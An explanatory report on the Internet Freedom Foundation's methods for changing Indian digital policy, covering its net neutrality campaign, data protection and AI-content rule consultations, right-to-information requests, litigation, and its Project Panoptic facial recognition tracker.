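# How the Internet Freedom Foundation seeks policy change in India: public consultations, information requests and litigation

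## The organisation, its methods and the Indian institutions they act on

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) is a non-profit digital rights organisation in New Delhi. It works on online speech, privacy, state surveillance, internet shutdowns and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. IFF tries to change Indian policy on these subjects in three main ways. It urges the public to respond when a ministry or regulator invites comments on a proposal. It files requests for official records under the Right to Information Act, 2005 (RTI requests). It also brings court cases, or helps other people bring theirs.

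The organisation grew out of SaveTheInternet.in, the 2015–16 volunteer campaign for net neutrality. Eight people from that campaign launched IFF on 15 August 2016, India's Independence Day: Apar Gupta, Raman Chima, Nikhil Pahwa, Kiran Jonnalagadda, Rachita Taneja, Rohin Dharmakumar, Karthik Balakrishnan and Aravind Sulekha. Volunteers ran IFF until 2018, when it hired its first staff and Gupta became executive director. Gupta, a former commercial litigator, had already appeared in several of the main Indian cases on speech and privacy. He stepped down in 2023, Prateek Waghre led IFF for about a year, and Gupta returned in November 2024 as founder director. He still held that post in July 2026, when Ullekh NP (2026) interviewed him for *Gen Z rewrote the rules of political campaigning, says IFF's Apar Gupta*.

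### Money and size

IFF takes no foreign funding. In its profile *Apar Gupta* (2019), Ashoka, the network of social entrepreneurs that elected Gupta a fellow, attributes this to the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, which restricts political activity by groups that accept money from abroad. Most Indian digital rights groups relied on foreign money and kept largely to research. Domestic donations left IFF free to lobby members of Parliament and go to court.

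They also left it small, with just over 110 members in 2019 by Ashoka's count. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Financial Disclosures* (2020) lists income of Rs 264,883 for November 2020 from 279 individuals, or about Rs 950 each. Of these, 249 were members who gave every month. IFF sought Rs 30 lakh (a lakh is 100,000) to pay one member of its litigation team for a year, according to Inc42's *Internet Freedom Foundation Seeks Donation To Grow Its Network Of Litigators*. At that rate, the November 2020 donations from individuals would have paid one litigator for about a month.

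Such income can also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to IFF's work. When new central bank rules on recurring card payments took effect in October 2021, IFF lost 70% of its memberships within weeks, leaving 177, according to an appeal by the Internet Freedom Foundation (2021). This meant a loss of Rs 2.5 to 3 lakh a month. Two years later, the Internet Freedom Foundation's *We need your help, now more than ever!* (2023) reported a gap of more than Rs 23 lakh between the year's income and spending, which IFF was covering from its savings.

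Ars Electronica's *Internet Freedom Foundation*, an entry that IFF wrote for an Austrian arts festival in 2022, lists 14 staff, including fellows and a trainee. Three were litigators. By then more than 3,000 people had given money at some point, as had organisations including the stockbroker Zerodha, the social media company ShareChat and UNESCO. UNESCO is less of an exception to the no-foreign-money rule than it looks, since the Act does not treat United Nations agencies as foreign sources. These figures are some years old and IFF may be larger or smaller now, but they give the right order of magnitude: about a dozen people, a few hundred regular donors, and a handful of lawyers facing the legal departments of a national government and more than thirty states and territories.

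### How IFF expects to bring about change

No formal document sets out IFF's theory of change, its account of how its activities lead to the results it wants, so a reader has to piece it together from short statements by IFF and profiles of Gupta. *About the Project*, on the site of IFF's facial recognition tracker, gives the most compact version. It describes recruiting members through public campaigns and taking them "towards institutional engagement with regulators, legislative bodies and courts".

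According to Ashoka's 2019 profile, IFF first explains an issue to people who have not followed it, through college seminars, Reddit threads, videos and satire. It then gathers supporters around a specific policy goal and launches a campaign, usually with a petition, which lets IFF show officials that the public shares its concern. IFF approaches the institution only after these steps, with a consultation response, a draft law or a lawsuit, depending on the campaign.

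Drafting laws has achieved the least so far. A campaign against criminal defamation gathered over 4,000 signatures, and the MP Tathagata Satpathy introduced a matching bill in 2017. Two more MPs introduced versions of a model privacy law that IFF wrote with other groups. None of these bills became law, as is usual for private member's bills, which are introduced by MPs outside the government. Parliament last passed one in 1970.

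RTI requests supply the evidence. Devdutta Mukhopadhyay, then at IFF, gives the example of internet shutdown orders from the state of Bihar in *Mapping the Cycle of Internet Censorship in India* (2020), an essay for the Global Network Initiative, a body of technology companies and rights groups. The orders showed that officials had blocked particular messaging services during unrest and left the rest of the internet running. Petitioners against the months-long shutdown in Jammu and Kashmir then cited them to argue that a total ban went further than necessary. A refusal can be useful too. When officials would not give the creator of a satirical website a copy of the order blocking it, the creator challenged the blocking system in the Delhi High Court.

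The theory has two strands, public pressure and documentary evidence, both directed at the institution. The first depends on IFF reaching people, mostly over social media, which it can no longer take for granted. *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (York, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the platform X told SFLC.in, another Indian digital rights group, of takedown requests from the Delhi Police covering 42 web addresses. The targets included accounts or posts belonging to IFF. Several of the targeted posts documented censorship. The police cited hate speech, defamation of the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, and safety and security.

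### Public consultations

India has no general statute requiring the government to consult the public before it legislates. Some Acts require a ministry to publish draft rules before finalising them. Everything else falls under the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, which a committee of the government's most senior civil servants adopted in January 2014.

Under the policy, a ministry should publish a draft bill or draft rules, or at least the main elements, for a minimum of 30 days. It should add a plain-language explanation, a justification, and an estimate of the effects on matters such as public finances, the environment and fundamental rights. Afterwards it should post a summary of the comments on its website and include one in the Cabinet papers. A ministry that thinks consultation is not feasible can skip it if it records its reasons for the Cabinet.

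The policy is an executive instruction without statutory force, so a ministry that ignores it breaks no law. A ministry can also comply fully and still reject every comment. A hundred thousand identical emails are no more legally binding than one, but they can make it politically harder for a minister to go ahead.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which decided the net neutrality question, has a stricter duty because its founding statute requires it to act transparently. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a TRAI regulation on compensation for dropped calls, partly because the regulator had not properly answered telecom companies' objections. TRAI's failure to address a well-argued comment can therefore become a ground for a lawsuit. The effect of a consultation also depends on whether it leads to regulations, which bind telecom companies, or recommendations, which only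 advise the government.

### RTI requests

The Right to Information Act covers public authorities at every level, from central ministries to city police forces. The right belongs to citizens, so an organisation normally files requests in the name of one of its people.

1. The applicant writes to the authority's public information officer, describes the records and pays a fee, which is Rs 10 for central bodies. States set their own. The applicant need not give a reason.
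2. The officer must reply within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the information concerns someone's life or liberty. Silence counts as refusal.
3. The applicant then has 30 days to file a first appeal with a more senior officer of the same authority, who has 30 days to decide and may stretch that to 45.
4. A second appeal, within 90 days, goes to an information commission: the Central Information Commission for central bodies, a state commission for state ones. It can order disclosure and fine the information officer Rs 250 a day, up to Rs 25,000.

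An authority that takes all the time the Act allows can delay an applicant for about two and a half months before the case reaches a commission. The Act sets no deadline for the commission's decision, and waits of a year or more are common. Either side can then take the matter to a High Court.

Section 8(1) of the Act lists the grounds on which an officer may refuse. Those that matter most for work on surveillance and censorship are:

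- harm to the security, strategic or economic interests of the state (clause a);
- commercial confidence and trade secrets, which officials can invoke for a supplier's technology (clause d);
- danger to a person's life or safety, or exposure of a confidential source (clause g);
- obstruction of an investigation or prosecution (clause h);
- Cabinet papers, until the government has taken its decision and the matter is complete (clause i);
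- personal information (clause j).

Clause (j) used to cover personal information only if it had no bearing on public activity or its release would invade someone's privacy without justification. Since November 2025, when an amendment made by the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 took effect, the clause has covered personal information without either condition. Section 8(2) still allows disclosure under any of these exemptions where the public interest outweighs the harm, and section 10 requires officials to release the part of a record that no exemption covers. The Delhi High Court held in 2007 that an authority relying on clause (h) must explain how disclosure would impede the investigation. Section 24 excludes listed intelligence and security agencies from the Act, except for information on alleged corruption or human rights violations.

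The low fee suits an organisation with IFF's budget. IFF's Gyan Tripathi counted 37 requests and one first appeal in a December 2021 report covering about two months' work. At Rs 10 each, the requests cost Rs 370. The replies can be uninformative, though. In *NIXI’s justification for 2 domains per person*, Tripathi (2022) describes asking the body that manages India's .in web addresses why anyone wanting more than two of them now needed its chief executive's written permission, and receiving the answer "national security".

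Rules outside the RTI Act can also keep information secret. Gupta told Ullekh NP that the government's website-blocking rules make every blocking order confidential, so the available counts come from answers to questions in Parliament. Those answers show that the number of blocked web addresses rose from 471 in 2014 to 6,775 in 2022. These totals cannot be used to check whether any single order was lawful.

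### Litigation

Article 32 of the Constitution gives everyone the right to take the state directly to the Supreme Court to enforce a fundamental right, such as free speech or personal liberty. Article 226 lets the High Courts enforce the same rights within their territories and act for "any other purpose", so they can also hear a complaint that an official exceeded the powers given by a statute. The Supreme Court often sends petitioners to a High Court first.

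Normally only the person whose rights are at stake can sue. From the late 1970s the Supreme Court relaxed this rule so that others could sue on behalf of the poor, prisoners and eventually the public. Such public interest litigation (PIL) allows an organisation to contest a surveillance system without finding someone who can prove they were a target.

A case begins with a petition. If the judges think it worth hearing, they issue notice, telling the government to reply. This is progress in a sense, and campaigners often announce it as such, but the court has not yet ruled on the merits. The judges may then grant interim relief, a temporary order that protects a party until judgment. The final judgment can take years. If officials disobey it, the petitioner can file a contempt petition.

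IFF has taken several roles in such cases, and how much credit it can claim depends on the role. As a petitioner, as in its 2019 challenge to India's surveillance laws, it decides what to ask for. As an intervener, it joins a dispute between others to make an argument the parties may not. Often, lawyers working with IFF represent a journalist, a website owner or an association, and the case belongs to the client. In other cases IFF has only supported someone else's lawyers with research, drafting or RTI findings. A judgment can be a victory for IFF's position in all four situations, but in the last, IFF may have contributed only a few pages out of thousands.

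For privacy cases the main legal yardstick comes from *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, in which nine Supreme Court judges held unanimously in August 2017 that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. Gupta was one of the lawyers in the case. The right is not absolute. The state may intrude on it if the intrusion meets these conditions:

- **Legal basis.** A law must authorise it. An internal police circular or a purchase order is not a law.
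- **Legitimate aim.** It must serve a proper public purpose, such as preventing crime.
- **Proportionality.** The means must have a rational connection to the aim and go no further than the aim requires. In its 2018 judgment on the Aadhaar identity scheme, the court developed this into a set of sub-questions, including whether a less intrusive measure would work as well.
- **Safeguards.** Procedures must exist to guard against abuse.

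The first three conditions come from an opinion that four of the nine judges joined, and the fourth comes from Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul's separate opinion. Lawyers now routinely argue all four together. The legal-basis condition is especially useful to IFF because Indian police forces have tended to buy surveillance technology first and look for legal authority afterwards. A petitioner who shows that no law authorises a system need not prove that the system is inaccurate or that anyone has misused it.

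### Judging the results

In its *2022 Year In Review* (2022), the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) credited five "important victories" in court that year to its own sustained efforts. Tech Policy Press' biography *Apar Gupta* credits the SaveTheInternet.in campaign with securing India's net neutrality safeguards. These claims may well be right, but they combine several things that can be true separately.

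Assessing each case starts with what IFF asked for, because a campaign that sought a ban but led only to a committee did not achieve its aim. The second step is to identify the formal decision, which may be a rule, an order, a judgment or the withdrawal of a proposal. The third is to check whether practice followed. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which banned "offensive" online messages, but police went on registering cases under it for years. Practice can also change without a formal decision, as when officials quietly drop a practice while a case is pending and no court ever rules on it.

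Cause is harder to establish than any of these. A ministry that withdraws a draft after a campaign may have been responding to the campaign, or to industry lobbying, a coming election, a coalition partner or its own lawyers. IFF also rarely acts alone, and when a dozen groups send similar objections, it is hard to tell how much any one of them mattered. The fact that a change followed a campaign is therefore weak evidence that the campaign caused it. Stronger evidence would be an authority adopting an argument from IFF's submission in its stated reasons, a final rule using IFF's wording, or a judgment relying on a document IFF obtained. Even stated reasons need some care, because a government has its own motives for saying that it listened to the public.

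## Mass responses to consultations, from net neutrality to data protection and AI

In April 2015, the SaveTheInternet.in campaign got more than a million people to write to TRAI, the telecom regulator, in support of net neutrality. TRAI banned discriminatory data pricing in February 2016. This is IFF's best-known victory, although the campaign's volunteers did not launch IFF until six months later. Since then, IFF has used similar methods on data protection, health records and AI, but far fewer people have taken part and the results have been much weaker.

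### The net neutrality campaign

An internet provider can breach net neutrality by blocking or slowing a website, or by charging different prices for data from different services. Zero-rating is the extreme form of this price discrimination, in which the provider charges nothing for data from selected sites or apps. Customers save money, but all other sites have to compete with those whose data is free.

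Within a few months, Indian operators tried several ways of charging different prices for different online services. In December 2014 Airtel announced extra charges for internet voice calls, which were reducing its income from ordinary calls. In February 2015 Facebook and Reliance Communications launched Internet.org, which gave Reliance customers free access to Facebook and a few dozen other sites that Facebook had approved. Airtel followed in April with its own zero-rating platform.

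On 27 March 2015, TRAI published a 118-page consultation paper, with 20 questions, on "over-the-top" services, such as WhatsApp and Skype, that run over the operators' networks. Vidya Subramanian argues in *By The People*, a study of the campaign as "clicktivism" (political action that takes only a click or two), that normally only specialists would have replied. The SaveTheInternet.in volunteers wrote a plain-language summary and drafted answers to all 20 questions. A link on their website opened an email to TRAI with the answers filled in, which visitors could edit or send unchanged.

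The volunteers hoped for 15,000 emails. On 11 April the comedy group All India Bakchod released a nine-minute video that explained the issue and sent viewers to the website. TRAI received 100,000 emails within two days and more than a million within about two weeks.

No rule came directly out of that consultation. On 9 December 2015 TRAI opened a narrower one, on whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for data from different websites and apps. Facebook saw this as a threat to Free Basics, its renamed Internet.org service. It warned its Indian users that Free Basics could soon be banned and gave them a button that sent TRAI an email of support. Subramanian cites an estimate that Facebook also spent Rs 300 crore (3 billion rupees) on advertising.

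TRAI sided with the volunteers. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, issued on 8 February, bar operators from charging different prices for data based on its content, or making deals that have the same effect. An operator that breaks the rule faces a fine of Rs 50,000 a day, up to Rs 50 lakh. Operators may still cut prices for emergency services and give away data that works on the whole internet. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days of the regulations being issued.

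The ban covered only pricing. Protection against blocking and slowing did not come until July 2018, when the telecom department approved recommendations TRAI had made the previous November.

### Why the campaign worked

TRAI's figures for the second consultation suggest that the number of emails did not decide the outcome. TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) gives a total of about 2.4 million replies. About 1.35 million came through an address set up to support Free Basics and another 544,000 through Facebook's mail system, nearly all of them in favour of the service. Save the Internet and similar forums accounted for about 484,000, though Subramanian gives a higher figure of more than 600,000 replies in favour of net neutrality. Facebook's side lost even though, on TRAI's count, it had almost four times as many replies as the volunteers.

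Both sides used templates, but TRAI said that most of the Save the Internet replies answered its questions, while most of Facebook's supported a product that the consultation paper had never mentioned. Before the consultation closed, TRAI asked the people who had sent Facebook's replies to write again and answer the questions. *Indian regulator slams Facebook in row over free Internet* (2016) quotes a January letter in which TRAI accused Facebook of turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". TRAI's chairman said the regulator wanted to know why people thought the answer was yes or no (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016).

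Reasoned answers mattered, but half a million copies of the same answers contain no more reasoning than one copy, which the volunteers could have submitted themselves. The copies probably made those answers politically harder to ignore. *Inside story of Facebook's biggest setback*, Gulf News' reprint of Rahul Bhatia's 2016 reporting for the Guardian, quotes an email in which Nikhil Pahwa, one of the campaign's leaders, set out the strategy. TRAI could ignore policy papers, Pahwa wrote, but "What they can't ignore is people". During the first campaign, the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi and the chief minister of Odisha, Naveen Patnaik, publicly supported net neutrality, members of Parliament debated it, and four websites left Internet.org.

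Subramanian concludes that only the public outcry made TRAI reverse its position, which seems too strong. Her main evidence for the original position is the March 2015 paper, which she treats as a set of recommendations. Its framing may well have favoured the operators, as Pahwa also believed, but it was a consultation paper, and TRAI had not yet decided anything.

By February 2016, TRAI also had a new chairman, who wanted a quick decision. According to Bhatia's sources, officials who met in January to draft the ruling had already decided to uphold net neutrality and were working out the details. The campaign had business allies, including the founders of the payments company Paytm and the restaurant app Zomato. Some telecom operators also opposed differential pricing, according to TRAI. The campaign's main opponent was a rich foreign company that many Indians, including some it had lobbied,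 thought was talking down to them.

It also helped that TRAI could act without waiting for a minister and had to give reasons. Those reasons are the best evidence that the comments had some effect. TRAI noted and adopted the argument in several responses that linked open internet access to the constitutional right to free speech. It also took up a concern, which it attributed to several comments, that differential pricing would make the wider internet less valuable by drawing people away from it. It did not say whose comments these were. TRAI also relied on a source outside the comments, an article by the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick, in deciding to impose a clear ban instead of judging each tariff separately.

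### Are template replies worth anything?

Critics of such campaigns argue that a template reply takes almost no effort to send, so it is weak evidence of how much the sender cares or understands. They also argue that the senders are unlikely to be typical of the public. Subramanian, who admires the campaign, concedes the second point. It ran mostly in English, which about 10.6% of Indians spoke at the 2011 census, and its supporters were largely urban and better off. The intended users of Free Basics, people who had never been online, were almost entirely absent from the debate.

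Campaigners argue that everyone who uses the internet has a stake in how it is run, and that long technical papers shut most of them out. A template makes it easier to respond, and senders can change the text if they disagree with it. This answers the complaint that template responses take little effort better than the complaint that they are unrepresentative. TRAI made a different argument about the majority of Indians, who were not yet online. It reasoned that letting operators choose what so many newcomers saw would shape their whole idea of the internet, and that it was unclear how people who could not afford data would ever move on to the paid version.

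In 2015 TRAI published the replies with the email addresses of more than a million senders, NDTV reported. It later told people to ask in their email if they wanted their address hidden.

### Data protection

IFF began its work on privacy by proposing a law of its own. It launched SaveOurPrivacy in mid-2018, while a government committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna was preparing a data protection bill. Choudhury (2018) reported in *Draft bill proposes Rs 1 crore fine, 3 year jail* that lawyers including Apar Gupta and Raman Chima had drafted a model law, the Indian Privacy Code, to guide the committee. Firstpost counted 11 organisations and about 468 individuals behind it in its early days.

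The MP D. Ravikumar introduced a revised version in the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, as a private member's bill in 2019. According to the house's record, *Introduction of the Personal Data and Information Privacy Code Bill*, the bill would have set conditions for state surveillance and created a Privacy Commission.

The government's own bill took much longer than the committee's deadline suggested. According to PRS Legislative Research, which analyses bills for MPs, the committee reported in July 2018, a bill followed in December 2019, and a parliamentary committee reported two years later. The government withdrew that bill in August 2022, published a shorter draft in November, and passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. IFF's briefs on the successive versions objected above all to the government's power to exempt its own agencies and to its control over appointments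 to the board that enforces the law. The Act contains both provisions and also narrowed the right to information, which IFF opposed too.

The effect of the comments is hard to judge because the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) did not publish them. When it consulted on the 2022 draft, and again on the draft rules under the Act in January 2025, it said it would keep submissions confidential so that people could comment freely. MeitY issued the final rules in November 2025 and said it had received 6,915 inputs. TRAI had posted the operators' and organisations' replies in full, which let anyone compare them with its decision, but nobody outside MeitY can make that comparison for the data protection rules.

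One privacy success in this period came without a consultation. In August 2022 the railways' ticketing company, IRCTC, invited bids from consultants to help it make money from passengers' data, with a revenue target of Rs 1,000 crore. IFF publicised and criticised the tender, and the press took up the story. Within days a parliamentary committee questioned IRCTC officials, who said they had withdrawn the tender because India had no data protection law yet. IFF's criticism probably helped draw attention to the tender, but the committee's summons put more immediate pressure on IRCTC. Now that the law exists, IRCTC could revive the idea without contradicting the reason it gave.

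### Explainers and work with Parliament

IFF still turns official documents into summaries that non-specialists can use, as SaveTheInternet.in did with TRAI's paper. SaveOurPrivacy made a video series with the business news outlet BloombergQuint, titled *#SaveOurPrivacy*, on privacy law and how it passes through Parliament.

Before parliamentary sessions, IFF prepares briefs for MPs that go through the relevant bills and suggest questions to ask ministers. Ministers' answers can be useful even when a bill is certain to pass, as the figures on website blocking were.

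IFF also writes to parliamentary committees. In May 2025 it collected signatures for a joint letter asking the committee reviewing the Income Tax Bill to reject forced decryption. Parliament passed the bill that August with the power to override access codes still in it.

### A challenge to short consultations

People can respond to a consultation only if they hear about it, have time to read the document, and understand its language. In 2020 IFF's lawyers raised this problem in the Delhi High Court on behalf of Satendra Singh, a doctor and disability rights activist.

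On 26 August 2020, the National Health Authority published a draft policy on handling patients' health data and gave the public until 3 September to comment. It later added a week, according to SaveOurPrivacy's *Delhi HC directs govt to consider representation regarding national Health Data Management*. The draft was available only online and only in English. Singh asked the court to declare the deadline unlawful and to extend the comment period to at least 60 days or until the pandemic restrictions ended. In the petition, as quoted in the order that LiveLaw published, Singh also sought a ruling that online-only consultations during a health emergency were unconstitutional if they made no provision for people excluded by language, disability or lack of internet access.

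The judges granted none of this, but told the government to consider Singh's complaint under the existing rules and closed the case. They did not decide whether the consultation had been adequate, a point Singh could raise in a later challenge to the final policy. Deccan Herald reported that the judges were concerned that cumbersome procedures would discourage the government from publishing policies at all.

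Singh then wrote to the health authorities, citing disability law, language law and the government's consultation policy, and asked them to restart the comment period and allow 30 days. The authority eventually accepted comments until 21 September. The total of 26 days was more than three times the original period but short of the policy's 30-day minimum.

### Rules on AI-generated media

In October 2025 MeitY proposed rules requiring platforms to label AI-generated content, including deepfakes. According to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*, IFF accepted that fake intimate images and election manipulation were real harms, but argued that the draft would also catch satire, remixes and harmless edits. In a statement published by the human rights group WITNESS, Gupta asked MeitY to withdraw the draft and write a new framework.

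MeitY issued final rules on 10 February 2026. The table sets four of IFF's demands beside them.

| What IFF wanted | What the final rules contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the draft | A revised version, in force ten days later | Ignored |
| A narrower definition of synthetic content | Exemptions for routine editing and accessibility changes, but none for satire as such | Partly adopted |
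| No compulsory label covering at least 10% of an image or video | A compulsory "prominent" label with no fixed size | Partly adopted |
| No automated checking of users' declarations | Large platforms must still check them | Ignored |

The exemptions appear in a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026), and the label appears in *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a summary by DSCI, a data security industry body.

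IFF cannot take sole credit for the two partial concessions. *AI content norms unimplementable* (Aryan, 2025) reported that technology companies had also called the draft vague and technically unworkable. MeitY extended the comment deadline by a week, as IFF had also wanted, after requests from industry (Sharma, 2025). But MeitY kept the requirement to check every user's declaration, which industry's main association had said was not feasible.

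The final rules were harsher than the October draft in one respect. They give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official or court order, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains. The previous limit was 36 hours, and the draft had not proposed changing it, so the public had no chance to comment on the change.

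IFF had less success with MeitY's general AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025. It had asked for binding duties on high-risk uses, especially by the state, and for an explicit basis in constitutional rights. In its own comparison, republished in The Wire as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, IFF found some of its ideas in the text, such as human oversight and ways for people to complain, but almost nothing enforceable. The guidelines rely mainly on voluntary commitments. IFF did credit MeitY with better wording on certifying AI-generated content.

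On 30 March 2026, MeitY proposed another amendment to the platform rules, which would require companies to follow its advisories and guidelines. On 21 April, while the consultation was still open, it added a requirement that labels on synthetic video stay visible throughout, and Chambers (2026) reports that it moved the deadline from 29 April to 7 May. IFF complained of "consultation fatigue". CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules* gives IFF's count of more than 5,000 people commenting, which is a large response for a technical amendment but about half a percent of what SaveTheInternet.in received in 2015. In August an official said that MeitY might bring the rule on advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

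## Project Panoptic and the use of information requests to investigate facial recognition

Facial recognition systems seldom came with a draft law or rule for the public to comment on, so IFF had to find out what authorities had bought before it could object. On 27 November 2020 it launched Project Panoptic, an online tracker of government facial recognition systems that relies heavily on RTI requests. Researchers, journalists and litigants have used its findings, but there is no clear case of an authority stopping or changing a system because of them.

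### How the tracker works

Project Panoptic's tracker covers facial recognition used for both verification and identification. The software turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Verification compares the face with one template to check that someone, such as a pensioner, is who they claim to be. Identification, which police mostly want, searches a whole database to find out who someone is.

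IFF usually learns of a system from a tender or a news report. It adds the system to the tracker, listing the agency, purpose, project stage and any known cost. It then sends the agency an RTI request and publishes the questions and what it learns from the reply. Volunteers from the software company Frappe and the data group DataKind Bangalore helped build the site.

Anushka Jain, who developed the tracker at IFF, wrote many of the requests. The fullest set of questions for the Delhi Police comes from Jain, in *RTI to Delhi Police on Facial Recognition*. They cover:

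- **Legal basis:** which law or rule authorises the technology, and whether the police took legal advice before buying it.
- **Assessment and rules:** whether the police studied the costs, feasibility or effects on privacy beforehand, and what guidelines officers follow.
- **Use:** what the police use the technology for, and whether they use it to identify people at protests or rallies.
- **Cost and supplier:** yearly spending, the tender documents, the bidders, and the contract with Innefu Labs, the company that won it.
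- **Databases:** where the stored images come from, where the police keep them, and who has access.

These questions follow the Supreme Court's privacy test, so an admission that no document exists can be as useful as a document. A police force that cannot name a law authorising its use of facial recognition fails the test's requirement for a legal basis. A force that never assessed the effects on privacy will struggle to show that it considered less intrusive methods.

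IFF sent much the same questions to other agencies, including the Odisha Police. Reusing questions saves time but can cause mistakes. For example, when the press reported that facial recognition would be part of security for Republic Day in 2022, Jain sent the Delhi Police 13 questions (*RTI to Delhi Police on R-Day Facial Recognition*). The last three were about a tender by a different agency, the National Crime Records Bureau.

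### From missing children to protests

The Delhi Police first acquired facial recognition to look for missing children. Sadhan Haldar, whose 13-year-old daughter had disappeared in 2014, petitioned the Delhi High Court in 2017. In early 2018 the court told the police to try out a private company's software for two weeks, Deccan Herald reported.

Accounts of how well the software worked conflict. Identity Week reported that the Ministry of Women and Child Development told the court the software had recognised 2,930 missing children in four days, out of about 45,000 checked. But that August, in a separate case about missing women, a lawyer for the police told the court that the software was "not good" and gave "only two per cent match". NDTV's *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018) and other reports described this as 2% accuracy, though it is unclear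 from the lawyer's quoted words what the percentage measured. India TV reported that the High Court later complained that the software had not helped solve any missing-child case. The 2,930 may therefore have been possible matches rather than confirmed ones.

The police kept the software, and in December 2019 The Indian Express reported that they were running it on crowds at public gatherings. IFF sent a legal notice demanding that they stop, then filed an RTI request on 24 January 2020. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delhi Police*, a case study on the tracker, recounts that the police replied within a month, citing Haldar's case as their legal authority and police investigations as their purpose. IFF calls this expansion of use "function creep", in which a system acquired for one purpose gradually takes on others. The reply is strong evidence for IFF's argument, because a court direction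 about finding lost children is poor authority for identifying protesters.

### The refusal and the appeal

IFF's next requests met more resistance. On 23 October 2020 it asked the Delhi Police whether they had used facial recognition in current investigations, whether it had led to arrests, how accurate it was, which databases they used, and whether they had assessed its effects on privacy. IFF sent a second request the same day, about traffic cameras, and a third in February 2021, about the use of facial recognition to investigate the 2020 Delhi riots.

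The police refused to answer the five questions, citing "section 8(d)" of the RTI Act. That section does not exist, and they presumably meant section 8(1)(d), which protects commercial secrets. A senior officer upheld the refusal, and IFF's second appeal reached the Central Information Commission on 5 February 2021. The commission heard it almost 17 months later, together with appeals over the other two requests.

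The Central Information Commission ruled in IFF's favour in *Anushka Jain vs Delhi Police* on 4 July 2022. The commission held that questions about arrests and accuracy had nothing to do with a supplier's commercial secrets, and that the refusal showed "no application of mind". It ordered new replies to the questions about facial recognition within three weeks and warned the information officer to be more careful, but imposed no fine.

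The police answered on 25 July 2022, 21 months after the October request. Tripathi and Jain, in *Explained*, an article for The Hindu, and The Indian Express (2022) described what the replies contained:

- The police treated a match with a similarity score above 80% as positive, and investigated further before taking legal action.
- They called a match below 80% a "false positive", but could still pursue it if they had other evidence.
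- They compared images with photographs of convicts and arrested people, taken under a 1920 law on identifying prisoners.
- They had not assessed the effects on privacy.
- They would not say whether the technology had led to arrests, because that could impede investigations.

The answer about databases may have been incomplete. According to The News Minute's *Explained*, The Indian Express found in 2019 that the police were also using a set of images of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" compiled from protest footage. An applicant often has no way to check whether an answer is complete, even after winning an appeal.

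### Why an 80% threshold is not 80% accuracy

The replies did not show that the Delhi Police's software was 80% accurate, although several news outlets reported that it was. The software scores how similar two faces' templates are, and the police treat a score above the similarity threshold as a match.

Accuracy depends on how often the software matches images of two different people (a false match) and how often it fails to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold, which is the score required for a match, reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. Nobody can work out either error rate from the threshold alone, and because suppliers use different scales, a threshold of 80 may be strict in one product and lax in another.

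Biometric Update had to correct its article *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* (2022) on this point. In National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused*, Jain rightly explained that similarity is not accuracy, but then wrongly said that the threshold implied "a 20% margin of error". The Indian Express treated the figures of 2% in 2018 and 80% in 2022 as an improvement, but they measure different things.

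Critics of the Delhi Police's threshold often cite a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's software at an 80% threshold. The software wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that 80% was too low for identifying people. The result and Amazon's reply are good reasons to ask the Delhi Police how they chose their threshold, which they have not explained. The Delhi Police use a different product, so the test does not measure how often their software makes mistakes.

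A hypothetical example shows why the false match rate matters so much. Suppose the police search for one face in a database of one million people, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. The expected number of wrong candidates is:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

The software would reject 99.99% of the wrong people but still produce about 100 wrong candidates per search. If the database contained the right person and the software found them, they would be one of about 101 candidates. Otherwise, every candidate would be wrong.

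A smaller database would produce fewer errors. The News Minute cites reported sizes for the Delhi database of between 20,000 and 350,000 records, which at the same assumed rate would give 2 to 35 wrong candidates per search. Live cameras produce more errors because every passer-by triggers a search. In The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, a business partner of the Spanish supplier Herta says that the watchlist for stations in eastern India contains about a million people and that one camera at the busiest station could scan 10,000 people in five minutes. At the assumed rate, that camera would produce a million false candidates in that time, so a usable live system needs a far lower false match rate.

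The Delhi Police's facial recognition system makes serious errors, though its actual error rate is unknown. In 2026 it flagged at least 25 people as present at a protest when records showed they were in jail, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026). Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* reports that these 25 were found in a check of 205 of the 2,873 people flagged. That is 12% of those checked, though the 205 may not be typical of the rest.

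### What the tracker's figures mean

The tracker's totals grew quickly at first and then stopped.

| Date | Systems listed | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 78 | 62 RTI requests, by IFF's summary |
| 2022 | 124 | |
| June 2024 | 170 | About 20 systems operating; about Rs 1,513 crore in total costs |
| June 2026 | 170 | 118 RTI requests; Rs 1,513.26 crore in total costs |

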